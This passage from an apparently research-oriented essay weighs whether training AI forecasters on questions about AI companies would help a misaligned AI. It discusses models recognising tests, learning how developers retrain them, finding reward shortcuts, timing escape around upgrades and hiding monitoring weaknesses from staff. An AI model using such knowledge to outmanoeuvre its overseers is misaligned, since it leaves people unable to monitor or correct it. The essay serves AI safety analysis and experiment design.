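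When the training repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 almost always failed. With 300 different wordings, it succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 2% before training. The task was harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model had to combine two facts, and the best model succeeded 9% of the time. Larger models did better, however. In another experiment, a model used one of these descriptions to find a shortcut to a higher reward, which an otherwise similar model never found.

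Models have improved since. According to *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a model asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born can now answer "Camilo José Cela" without first writing down that she was born in 1989. Evans also lists an experiment in which a model learned from documents how its developer would retrain it, and changed its behavior accordingly.

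A model can also learn general knowledge from practice at making choices. In another of Evans's examples, a model trained to make risky financial decisions on data that never mentioned risk afterwards described itself as risk-loving. A forecaster could pick up the rule that AI companies delay a release when testers complain, even if no article states it.

For step 5, the model also has to realize that the facts apply to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. If the story says the actor needs a daily medicine, he won't look for it until he suspects he is that actor. Recognizing themselves is a small obstacle for most AI assistants, because their developers train them to say who made them.

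The model also needs a rough estimate of the current date, and forecasting practice might make that estimate less accurate. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that models learn to state the current year only in the later training that turns them into assistants, and that the years mentioned in that training influence their answer. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then acted as if it were the 19th century in other contexts too. Training on thousands of questions set in October 2024 could leave a model acting as if it were still 2024, unless it learns to take the date from the prompt.

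### What each kind of question teaches

Questions about AI differ in how much they teach a model about its overseers:

| Subject | Example | What the forecaster learns | Use to a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Will any model pass 90% on a programming test by August? | How fast scores rise | Small |
| Release dates | Will Orrin release its next model by March 1? | How long development and testing take | Moderate |
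| Company decisions | Will Orrin cut its prices if a rival does? | Which pressures executives give in to | Moderate |
| Safety practice | Will Orrin delay a model that fails a safety test? | What developers check and what makes them act | Large |
| The model's own successor | Will Orrin replace this model before June? | How long the model has left | Large |

*AI and Its Consequences* includes a question of the first kind, whether a leading AI system will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of August 2026. It puts the chance at 85%. A forecaster can answer such questions fairly well without knowing anything about how AI companies work. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and extended the trend. A forecast made this way in September 2024 would have underestimated progress only slightly, even though a new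 type of model, trained to reason at length, was about to speed it up.

Questions about a model's successor matter most, because a misaligned AI that expects its overseers to replace it soon has little to lose by trying to escape. A company might also ask its current model whether the next one will be ready by June and use the answer to set the release date, which would let the model influence its own replacement.

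Questions about release dates also overlap with questions about safety. The question about Orrin's release date taught the forecaster about safety testing, because testing delayed the release. A developer who removed only the questions that mention safety would leave this one in.

The most worrying subjects may be rare in training. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write for questions about AI. An automated question writer can produce thousands of questions about scores and dates, but it would have more trouble writing questions about whether a company has become less careful.

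### How well AI predicts AI research

AI researchers often have more ideas than they can test, so they would like to know in advance which will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. Some pairs were methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. A language model had to predict which idea in each pair did better on most of the tests in the conference paper.

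After training on 6,000 pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, scored around 50%. The researchers describe this as no better than guessing, which slightly understates the untrained models' performance. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that flipped a coin each time would score only 25%.

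The trained system also beat experts who voted in groups of five, getting 29 of 45 language-processing pairs right compared with their 22. The sample is too small to rule out luck.

The training probably drew on what GPT-4.1 already knew, since the same 6,000 pairs improved the older, weaker GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%. What GPT-4.1 learned was also hard to see. It reached 77% when it learned to answer immediately, but only 48% when it learned from its own written reasoning. If a forecaster's knowledge of its developer were similarly hard to see, overseers might not find it by reading what the forecaster writes.

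Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had more success with written reasoning. Their small 8-billion-parameter model was right 71% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 77% when it didn't, while GPT-5 was right 61% of the time without training on the task. Their main test is less demanding as a forecast, because the test ideas come from the same years as the training ideas and the model may have been trained on text about some of them.

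Models without forecasting training have become useful at a related task, predicting the results of machine-learning experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to small machine-learning programs, then asked five leading models how much each change would affect the program's score. The models correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 69 to 82% of the changes, but they all underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

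A model can also get much better at predicting which experiments will work without any training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to rank new experiments by how well they would work. Putting the results of earlier experiments in the prompt raised the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Results from other research projects also helped, but less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate set of tests.

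Giving models the earlier results made more difference than the choice of model. In one of the research projects, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the worst model with those results scored higher (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Making a model reason for longer barely helped.

| Study | What the AI predicted | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two ideas did better | About 52% right (GPT-4.1) | 77% after training |
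| Mule and colleagues | Which of two ideas did better on one test | 20 to 30% right (Qwen3-8B) | 77% after training |
| Bansal and colleagues | Whether a change would raise or lower a score | 69 to 82% right | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | The order of possible experiments, from best to worst | Rank correlation 0.51 | 0.77 with earlier results in the prompt |

It is harder to tell whether AI can predict what researchers will work on. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models read the recent papers on a topic and propose five ideas, then checked whether papers from the next few months matched any of them. Given a short summary of recent papers, GPT-4.1 had at least one match 76% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did 95% of the time. But the smaller model's ideas were vaguer, which makes a match more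 likely.

All these studies are about experiments and papers, not the people who run AI companies. A misaligned AI could use this forecasting skill to judge which safety methods will work, but the skill wouldn't help it learn when its developer reads the logs.

### What a model can look up

AI companies publish safety policies and test results, and journalists report on their disputes and delays. A model with a search tool can find this information without being trained to forecast. The system in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cited 212 sources on whether the rate of colds would halve, and a similar system could research its own developer just as thoroughly.

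Training still makes a difference for three reasons. First, the model may have no search tool, as in many safety tests. Second, the useful pattern may not be on any web page, such as a company's unstated habit of giving way when a rival releases something. Third, searching leaves a record. If a customer-service system looks up how its developer reviews conversations, overseers can see the search, but they can't easily see it recall the same information from training.

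Wang and colleagues' result suggests that overseers could keep records of AI companies' past decisions in a separate file, give a forecaster the file for one question, and take it away afterwards. The forecaster would have the information for that question and wouldn't carry it into other tasks. Nobody knows yet whether this works as well for company decisions as for experiments, which have far more consistent records.

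### Forecasts of AI progress have been too low

AI forecasters do about as well as professionals on Wilson's tournament questions, but Alexander calls AI itself a "forecasting anomaly", a subject on which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The seven Millennium Problems are famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

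One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. But Todd lists many others, nearly all in the same direction:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
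| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

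Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The five misses in the table are closer to one or two large mistakes than to five independent ones, because if AI as a whole improves faster than people expect, forecasts of test scores, revenue and mathematics all go wrong together.

Forecasts of AI haven't always been too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI experts six years later and judged their overall view of progress "just right". Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

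Todd attributes the recent mistakes partly to a change of pace. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the old and new ones. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve that test scores follow. A rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 5% to 10% in a year, someone who expects it to gain the same number of points each year forecasts 20% two years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling forecasts 40%.

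Forecasting habits that usually work may make this worse. Metaculus tells its simple bots that the world usually changes slowly, which is sound advice for elections and wars but has been poor for AI. Training on thousands of ordinary news questions would reward the same caution about predicting rapid change.

Knowing more about AI companies might help people forecast AI progress. According to Todd, the companies' leaders were the main group that expected progress to be faster than it was, and they were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months. Their inside knowledge may explain why their forecasts were so close, although they also had a commercial reason to be optimistic and may have been lucky that progress was fast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a well-known model of when AI would match people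 predicted progress that was too slow, partly because it underestimated the growth in effective computing power. That growth depends in part on how much companies are willing to spend. If so, forecasters need to understand company decisions to predict AI progress, and this is some of the knowledge that worries the critics.

### Whether to leave these questions out

The main argument for leaving these questions out of training is that doing so has little effect on forecasting in other areas. News questions cover thousands of subjects, and a forecaster can learn calibration from court cases and elections. It is also easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove it later, because attempts at removal may only hide it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers filtered a model's pretraining data. The filtering removed an unwanted ability with limited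 harm to others, and one version of the method worked better on larger models.

But those experiments filtered the original training text, and forecasting practice comes later, after the model has learned a great deal about AI companies. Leaving out the questions would avoid adding to this knowledge or making the model better at using it, but it wouldn't remove any of it.

A model might also work out what its developers left out of its training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues studied whether models can piece together missing information from hints scattered through their training. For instance, a model that saw only pairs of numbers, such as 4 and 14 or 5 and 17, could state the rule connecting them (multiply by three and add two). A forecaster that practiced on drug companies and their regulators would learn a lot about how companies in general treat safety tests,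 and might correctly guess that AI companies are similar.

The strongest reason to keep the questions is that overseers need the answers. A regulator deciding whether to require outside testing wants to know how capable next year's models will be and whether companies will keep their promises. Alexander adds that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, but many people who work on AI safety already do, so good forecasts about AI could quickly influence policy and grants. Forecasts about AI also have the most room for improvement.

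Developers can train a model on some of these questions and leave out others. They have little reason to leave out questions about test scores, revenue and computing power, which teach a model little about its overseers and cover the subjects where recent forecasts were worst. Questions about safety practice and a model's own successor teach it more about its overseers. Developers could leave these out of the training of any model that will act on its own, and put them to a separate model that only makes forecasts. They would also have to keep that model's answers off the public web, because later models might learn from them.

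### How to measure the effect

An experiment could use an invented company, as Berglund and colleagues used invented chatbots, so that no model could already know about it. Suppose the news articles written for the experiment show that Orrin always tests its models on travel bookings. Researchers would train three copies of one model:

- The forecaster practices on questions about real AI companies and about Orrin, some of which it can answer well only by noticing the habit.
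- The comparison copy practices on the same number of questions about car makers and an invented airline.
- The reader learns to predict the text of the Orrin articles, without forecasting anything.

The researchers would then tell each copy that Orrin made it and give it travel bookings and other tasks, without a search tool. They would record whether it says a booking is a test when asked, whether it says so unprompted, and whether it behaves more carefully on bookings than on other tasks. These need separate measurements because, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains, a model can recognize a test without mentioning it or acting on it.

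The comparison copy matters because this kind of training might make any model more suspicious. Heidari and colleagues cite a study in which models were much more likely to mention being in a test after reinforcement learning meant only to make them more capable.

Finally, all three copies would forecast new events at real AI companies, with and without search. This would show how much less accurate forecasts are when developers leave the questions out of training, and how much of that loss search recovers.

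Suppose the comparison copy labels 50% of the bookings as tests, the forecaster 60% and the reader 85%. Forecasting practice would have added 10 percentage points and reading the articles 35, so developers should worry more about the articles in a model's ordinary training than about its forecasting questions. The researchers would need about 390 bookings per copy to reliably detect a difference as small as 10 points. If the forecaster were no better than the comparison copy at spotting tests but clearly better at predicting AI companies, the case for leaving these questions out of training would be weak.

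## Whether these abilities arrive with general capability anyway

One reply to the objection is that these abilities would arrive anyway as AI becomes more generally capable. This challenges the objection's third premise, that they would come later or be weaker without deliberate work. The evidence that they would arrive anyway is fairly strong for forecasting the next few months, but much weaker for strategy over many years.

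### Forecasting scores and general capability

*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, compared models' Brier scores with two rough measures of general capability. The scores had a correlation of −0.68 with models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and −0.67 with the logarithm of the computing power used to train the models. The correlations are negative because lower Brier scores are better.

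Among newer models too, the more capable ones forecast better. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 across 23 models between ForecastBench results and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. For forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, the correlation was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.48 over all ranges.

For comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Forecasting therefore seems to correlate with general capability about as strongly as unrelated skills correlate with each other. The relationship may be slightly weaker than that, because an index that averages many tests is less noisy than a single benchmark and should correlate better with other measures.

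Epoch AI points out that correlations like these are easy to get when the models were released years apart, because newer models are better at almost any task. Lee and colleagues' models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Two abilities that both improve every year will be correlated even if neither depends on the other, so the correlation alone can't show that forecasting would have improved without anyone working on it.

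Better evidence comes from models tested without a scaffold, search tool or extra training by the testers. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best such models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions when they couldn't see the market price. Across all questions, including those where models could copy the price, the best score fell from 0.131 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (February 2025), or about 0.016 points a year. Extending this trend, Bastani and colleagues expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

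Even this doesn't quite show what would happen if nobody worked on forecasting, because AI companies don't publish everything they train their models on. xAI and Google DeepMind are among the leaders on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, and companies that compete there may well train their general models on some forecasting questions.

de Neufville connects the recent gains to reasoning in general. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, until they started solving important open problems in mathematics.

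### Where more capable models do worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models are worse at forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing, such as cases in an epidemic or house prices in a bubble. The models had to give a range of likely values instead of a probability for a yes-or-no question.

Suppose cases of a disease have doubled every week until there are 640, and two models forecast the number of cases ten weeks later. The weaker model gives a 10% chance of more than 5,000 cases. The stronger model identifies the doubling more accurately and gives a 10% chance of more than 500,000. If the outbreak then shrinks to 300 cases, the stronger model's range was much further off. A yes-or-no question might not reveal this, because both models could have given the same probability to "more than 640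 cases".

In Freeciv, the correlation between models' capability and accuracy fell from +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. Merrill and colleagues found a similar reversal in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, from +0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks ahead. On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, the more capable models still did better.

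Accelerating growth seems to be essential to the effect. When Merrill and colleagues tested invented series that grew in a straight line and then crashed, the more capable models did better. Telling the models what they were forecasting sometimes helped. It reversed the effect for COVID but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them, but still followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

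Apart from the measles records, the real-world examples all come from periods when growth did break, so they don't show how often models would make this mistake in practice. They still show that general progress won't necessarily fix every weakness in AI forecasting. If developers had to correct this one deliberately, the third premise would be true of it. A misaligned AI with this weakness might see people giving it more and more access, expect this to continue, and wait for an opportunity that never comes.

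### A lead of six to nine months

Specialized forecasting systems are ahead of ordinary models, and the size of their lead shows roughly how much deliberate work has added. Metaculus estimated this lead from a tournament in fall 2025. The five best bots with scaffolds beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, while plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the bots were about 6 to 12 months ahead, and Metaculus put the lead at nine months.

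In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put ordinary chatbots 9 to 12 months behind the best specialized systems. By November, Alexander put them about six months behind and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. The specialized systems' lead may be shrinking, but both figures are one person's rough estimates, so the change could be noise.

According to the November estimate, general models would have reached the same level around May 2027 if all specialized work had stopped in November. A misaligned AI built on a general model after that date would have the ability with or without the specialized work.

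Stopping the specialists could delay progress in AI forecasting by more than six months, because the developers of general models may be keeping up partly by copying the specialists' methods. Alexander thinks the forecasting startups have little to protect their lead and expects the big AI companies to imitate them. If general models improve at forecasting this way, they would improve more slowly without the specialists.

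Focused training can also improve forecasting much more than a scaffold does. Turtel and colleagues' training improved a small model's Brier score by 0.068, enough to beat a model seven times its size. At 0.016 points a year, general progress would take more than four years to produce the same gain. This comparison is very rough, because the questions were different and the small model started barely better than guessing. The best general models have much less room to improve from the same training, and they are also the most likely to be dangerous if misaligned.

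### Who else would do the work

Companies that stand to profit from accurate forecasts will keep improving AI forecasters even if everyone worried about AI safety stops working on them. Hedge funds such as Bridgewater already try to hire human superforecasters, and an AI from Preseen beat every human in a Metaculus finance tournament. One startup founder told Alexander that their AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises or falls, though Alexander notes that this could be luck.

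Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that extra effort might bring forward the applications with the most obvious commercial value by only weeks or months, but might bring forward those that are harder to imagine or less profitable by many months or even years.

Predicting next month's share prices is clearly a profitable application, but advising a government on how to negotiate a treaty about AI over ten years probably isn't. Traders also have a reason to keep their best methods secret. Commercial work could therefore produce very good forecasters without improving the general models that a misaligned AI would be built on, or the tools available to overseers.

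### Why strategy may lag behind

Feedback becomes scarcer the further ahead a forecast looks. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Finnveden expects AI systems to learn in different ways at different ranges:

| Range | Feedback available | How AI could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Plentiful, since each day's news settles many questions | Training on huge numbers of automatically written questions |
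| One to 12 months | Limited | Testing which kinds of reasoning lead to good forecasts, then teaching those |
| More than a year | Almost none in time to be useful | Human judgment, guided by what worked at shorter ranges |

Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem for long-range forecasts. Someone who made a thousand five-year forecasts in 2019 would have got many of them wrong for the same reason, the pandemic, so they would have learned much less than from a thousand independent results. Finnveden suggests training a capable model only on text that is at least three years old, or even 30 or 300, and testing its long-range forecasts against what happened. There may be too little old text for this without a lot of artificial data, and dating documents reliably is surprisingly difficult. But work like this could improve long-range forecasting, and companies have little commercial reason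 to do it.

Grand strategy gets even less feedback. Dai argues that AI is speeding up the fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, such as mathematics and programming, while long-range strategy, philosophy and even economics lag behind. Dai can't trust an AI to judge whether a paper from an unfamiliar field reaches reasonable conclusions, even after asking it to think hard. One reader replied that models are also getting better at checking their own reasoning, which should help in every field.

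Dai's list of fields with quick feedback also includes manipulating people, because a model can learn immediately whether somebody liked its answer. If Dai is right, ordinary AI progress will make a misaligned AI persuasive early, while overseers wait longer for good strategic advice. That would be a reason to work on strategic reasoning deliberately, but the work could also give a misaligned AI strategic skill it didn't yet have.

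Knight Lee's *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. People who made bad long-term decisions left fewer descendants, so natural selection favored good judgment for hundreds of thousands of years. It favored engineering skill less, because once one person had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it. AI companies can test an engineering design quickly, but to test long-term judgment they would have to let an AI make a decision and wait years for the result. AI might therefore overtake people in engineering well before it overtakes them in strategy.

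A commenter, Seth Herd, objected that people learn judgment mainly from stories of other people's successes and failures, rather than from their own mistakes, and that an AI can read far more of those stories. Lee accepted this but doubted that it would help much, because people mostly pass on stories that are surprising or that confirm what they already believe. Plenty of people know a lot of history and still judge new situations badly. Lee also conceded that an AI with ordinary judgment might make better decisions than people just by thinking longer and with less ego.

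An AI that is highly capable at engineering but poor at strategy could still be dangerous. Lee suggests that an AI able to build self-replicating machines might need no more strategic skill than a chatbot has, and that it might carelessly build a successor that is both misaligned and better at strategy. But Lee thinks overseers would have a better chance of controlling the first system if it were poor at strategy.

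The third premise is strongest here. If strategic ability lags behind technical ability by default, there could be a period when AI systems do excellent technical work, including alignment research, but are still bad at outmaneuvering the people who check that work. Improving AI's strategic reasoning could shorten that period. Nobody knows how long it would otherwise last, and Lee offers no estimate.

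### The reply shrinks the benefits too

Suppose an ability will arrive in two years anyway, and deliberate work brings it forward by nine months. The work makes a difference only during those nine months. If the ability does 5 units of good and 3 units of harm a month, the work adds 45 units of good and 27 of harm, for a net gain of 18. If the work brings the ability forward by only two months, it adds 10 units of good and 6 of harm, for a net gain of 4.

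If work on an ability brings it forward by m months, and each of those months adds a benefit of b and a harm of h, the work's net effect is m(b − h). Reducing m makes the effect smaller but never makes a harmful project beneficial. For example, if the ability did 3 units of good and 5 of harm a month, bringing it forward by two months would do 4 units of net harm, and bringing it forward by one month would still do 2.

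Someone who defends work on AI forecasting by saying that the ability will arrive anyway therefore can't also credit the work with all of the ability's benefits. Counting two months of harm (6 units) against five years of benefit (300 units) would be a mistake, because people would have had nearly all of that benefit without the work. Critics would make the opposite mistake if they blamed a forecasting project for everything a misaligned AI might ever do with better foresight. The argument that forecasting will arrive anyway also weakens the case for funding the work, since a project that changes very little may not be worth its researchers' time.

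### When a few months matter

The calculation treats every month the same, but Forethought argues that when AI is improving quickly, a short speed-up can determine whether a protective ability arrives before the danger it protects against.

For example, a government might have to decide in March 2027 whether to let a company release a powerful model. If deliberate work made a reliable forecaster for such decisions available in February instead of June, those four months would account for all of the forecaster's benefit to that decision.

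The harm depends on whether a capable misaligned AI is active during the same four months. If the first such AI appears in 2028, it will have the ability either way, so the work adds no danger. If it appears in April 2027, it will have better foresight for the two months until June than it would have had without the work. By this reasoning, bringing an ability forward is safest while AI systems are still too weak to use it against their overseers, and becomes riskier as they get stronger.

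Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, consider whether work on useful AI applications could also speed up AI progress overall. They think that some tools, such as those for negotiation, would have little effect, but that automating research in one area could help automate it in others. An AI forecaster that predicts elections probably wouldn't speed up AI research, but one that predicts which machine-learning experiments will succeed might. If it did, overseers would have less time to prepare for more capable AI, and the forecaster's developers would have to weigh that against its benefits.

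### Work that lasts

Finnveden warned in 2024 that much of the work on AI forecasting might not matter after a couple of years. One reason is the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to work better than methods that build in human knowledge. The other is that companies have huge incentives to build better AI agents, which will also improve forecasting. Finnveden therefore expected future forecasters to move flexibly between different considerations instead of following the fixed steps of a scaffold.

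Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of older translation programs, which deep learning made obsolete. They add that a project may only replace work a company would have done anyway. But markets might take a year or two to catch up, and a temporary lead can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time or helps people make further progress.

To avoid wasted effort, Finnveden recommended projects that benefit from more computing power, such as having AI systems write forecasting questions and find the answers. Several groups have since done this, including Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues. That supports the warning that others might do the work, though it doesn't show that they would have done it as soon without encouragement.

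Choosing durable projects makes it harder to argue that these abilities would arrive anyway. A scaffold written for one model may be useless in a year, so neither its benefits nor its harms last long. A method for producing millions of good training questions could improve every later generation of models, including any that are misaligned. Its supporters can argue that the lasting benefits outweigh the lasting harms, but not that it will have a lasting effect on overseers and none on AI systems.

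### Use and trust without more ability

Some work helps people use AI forecasts without making any model better at forecasting. Forethought mentions improving a tool's interface, building a trusted brand and preparing important institutions to adopt it. Giving a regulator access to an AI company's existing forecasting model, for example, doesn't improve the model. The reply that these abilities will arrive anyway is most useful for defending this sort of work, because general AI progress can bring the ability to forecast without getting overseers to use it.

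It also matters who gets access first. Finnveden thinks that AI companies will have a large advantage because they control the best models, and that it could be essential for governments and opposition parties to get strong forecasting tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. If access is left to the market, trading firms might get the tools years before regulators do.

Trust also takes time to build. A regulator that starts recording an AI forecaster's predictions in 2026 will have two years of results by 2028. If it waits until 2028 to start, it won't have that record, even if it has a better model. Tests on past events would be a poor substitute, because the model's training data might include the outcomes. The older record would still be only partial evidence about a new model, which might have different weaknesses or goals.

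Finnveden gives another reason to start early. People may be more willing to support a new way of finding the truth before they know what it will show, because they expect it to support their views. Two political parties might agree today to consult an AI forecaster about the effects of proposed AI laws. Once the forecaster predicts that one party's law will fail, that party has a reason to reject the forecaster.

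## What human overseers gain

The objection's fourth premise is that a misaligned AI would gain more from better forecasting and strategy than its overseers would. People who reject this premise think overseers have more to gain because they currently have little foresight about AI.

### Unforced errors

Lukas Finnveden of Forethought thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from unforced errors, meaning people's own mistakes rather than the AI's skill. For example, suppose the executives of an AI company give a new model access to all their computers because they think there is a 1% chance it will try to escape. If the evidence supports 15%, and they would have restricted the model's access had they known, a better forecast would have prevented the mistake.

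Finnveden estimates that the risk of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if everyone who mattered had well-calibrated beliefs about it, but giving people such beliefs takes much more than a good forecaster. Suppose these beliefs would lower the chance of a takeover from 10% to 4%. An AI forecaster that achieved a tenth of that reduction would lower the chance to 9.4%. If work on the forecaster also raised the chance by about 6% in relative terms, it would return to 10% and the benefit would disappear.

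Some people also take risks for reasons other than false beliefs. An executive who thinks a model is dangerous may still release it because a rival is about to release one that is just as dangerous. Forecasts could help if both companies trusted the same forecaster, because each would know that the other had seen the same warning. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests that AI systems with good track records could help different parties reach similar expectations. The companies would still need a way to check that neither broke any deal they made.

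### Making hidden ability usable

An ability is especially dangerous when a misaligned AI has it but its developers can't use it. Finnveden points out that the AI could draw on abilities that people lack, and could surprise them if they didn't know it had those abilities. Work on forecasting might therefore reduce the danger by helping developers use the AI's abilities, even if it also made the AI more capable overall.

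Suppose a model can find 10 weaknesses in its developer's monitoring but lists only 4 when the staff ask, because nobody has trained it to do this task well. The staff fix those 4, which leaves 6 that the model could exploit. After practice at predicting how monitoring fails, the model can find 12 weaknesses and lists 10 of them. If the staff fix all 10, only 2 remain.

Whether the work reduces the danger depends on how many of the listed weaknesses the staff fix and whether the model lists them honestly. In this example, the danger falls only if the staff fix more than a third of the weaknesses on each list. If they fix only a quarter, the number left rises from 9 to 9.5.

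Finnveden expects models to start with some understanding of forecasting and strategy from their original training. Practice would then add some new ability and make some existing ability usable. Finnveden guesses, without full confidence, that practice would somewhat reduce the amount of ability that people can't use. Wen and colleagues' results on predicting AI research fit this, because their training seems to have drawn on what GPT-4.1 already knew.

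However, making a model's ability easier for people to use may also make it easier for the model to use. Better instructions and scaffolds carry less of this risk than training because they don't change the model.

### Who has more room to improve

A misaligned AI capable enough to threaten its overseers can probably already reason well, so better forecasting methods might not help it much. A regulator with three analysts and hundreds of decisions to make has more room to improve. It can't hire human superforecasters for each decision, but it can easily afford an AI forecaster.

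Overseers can also share what they learn. If a forecaster correctly predicts that a safety test will miss a certain kind of deception, every company, regulator and outside tester that uses the test can benefit. Forethought adds that exploiting other people's ignorance becomes harder when many people have access to similar analysis. But if overseers all rely on one forecaster, they will all repeat its mistakes.

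The AI's main advantage is that it can act on an insight immediately. Suppose a forecaster warns on March 1 that a model could escape during a computer upgrade on March 15. The model could be ready within minutes of working this out for itself. If the committee that can postpone the upgrade doesn't meet until March 20, the overseers gain nothing from the warning. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to, for example, postpone any upgrade when the forecast risk of escape is above 5%.

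### Trials of people with AI help

An early trial found that AI help made people much better at forecasting. In November 2023, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) had 991 people forecast six end-of-year numbers, such as the dollar's value in rubles. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, told to follow the principles of superforecasting. A second group could consult the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. The control group had a weaker chatbot, told not to give forecasts.

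The average error was 24% lower than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% lower with the bad one. The bad assistant's success is surprising, because its own forecast of how many migrants would reach Europe by sea was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good one. When one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network is excluded, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

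People may therefore have benefited partly from discussing the questions or seeing a specific number, even when the advice was poor. The trial can't show how they would have done without a chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether AI help made people's forecasts too similar, which would make averaging them less useful, but found no consistent evidence of this.

Now that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best people, it also matters whether a person with AI does better than the AI alone. In a small pilot study, Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with or without one of four AI models. Ming then sorted those with AI by how they had used it:

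| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI scored an average of about 0.136, barely better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Those who used AI to check a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their existing view rather than to challenge it.

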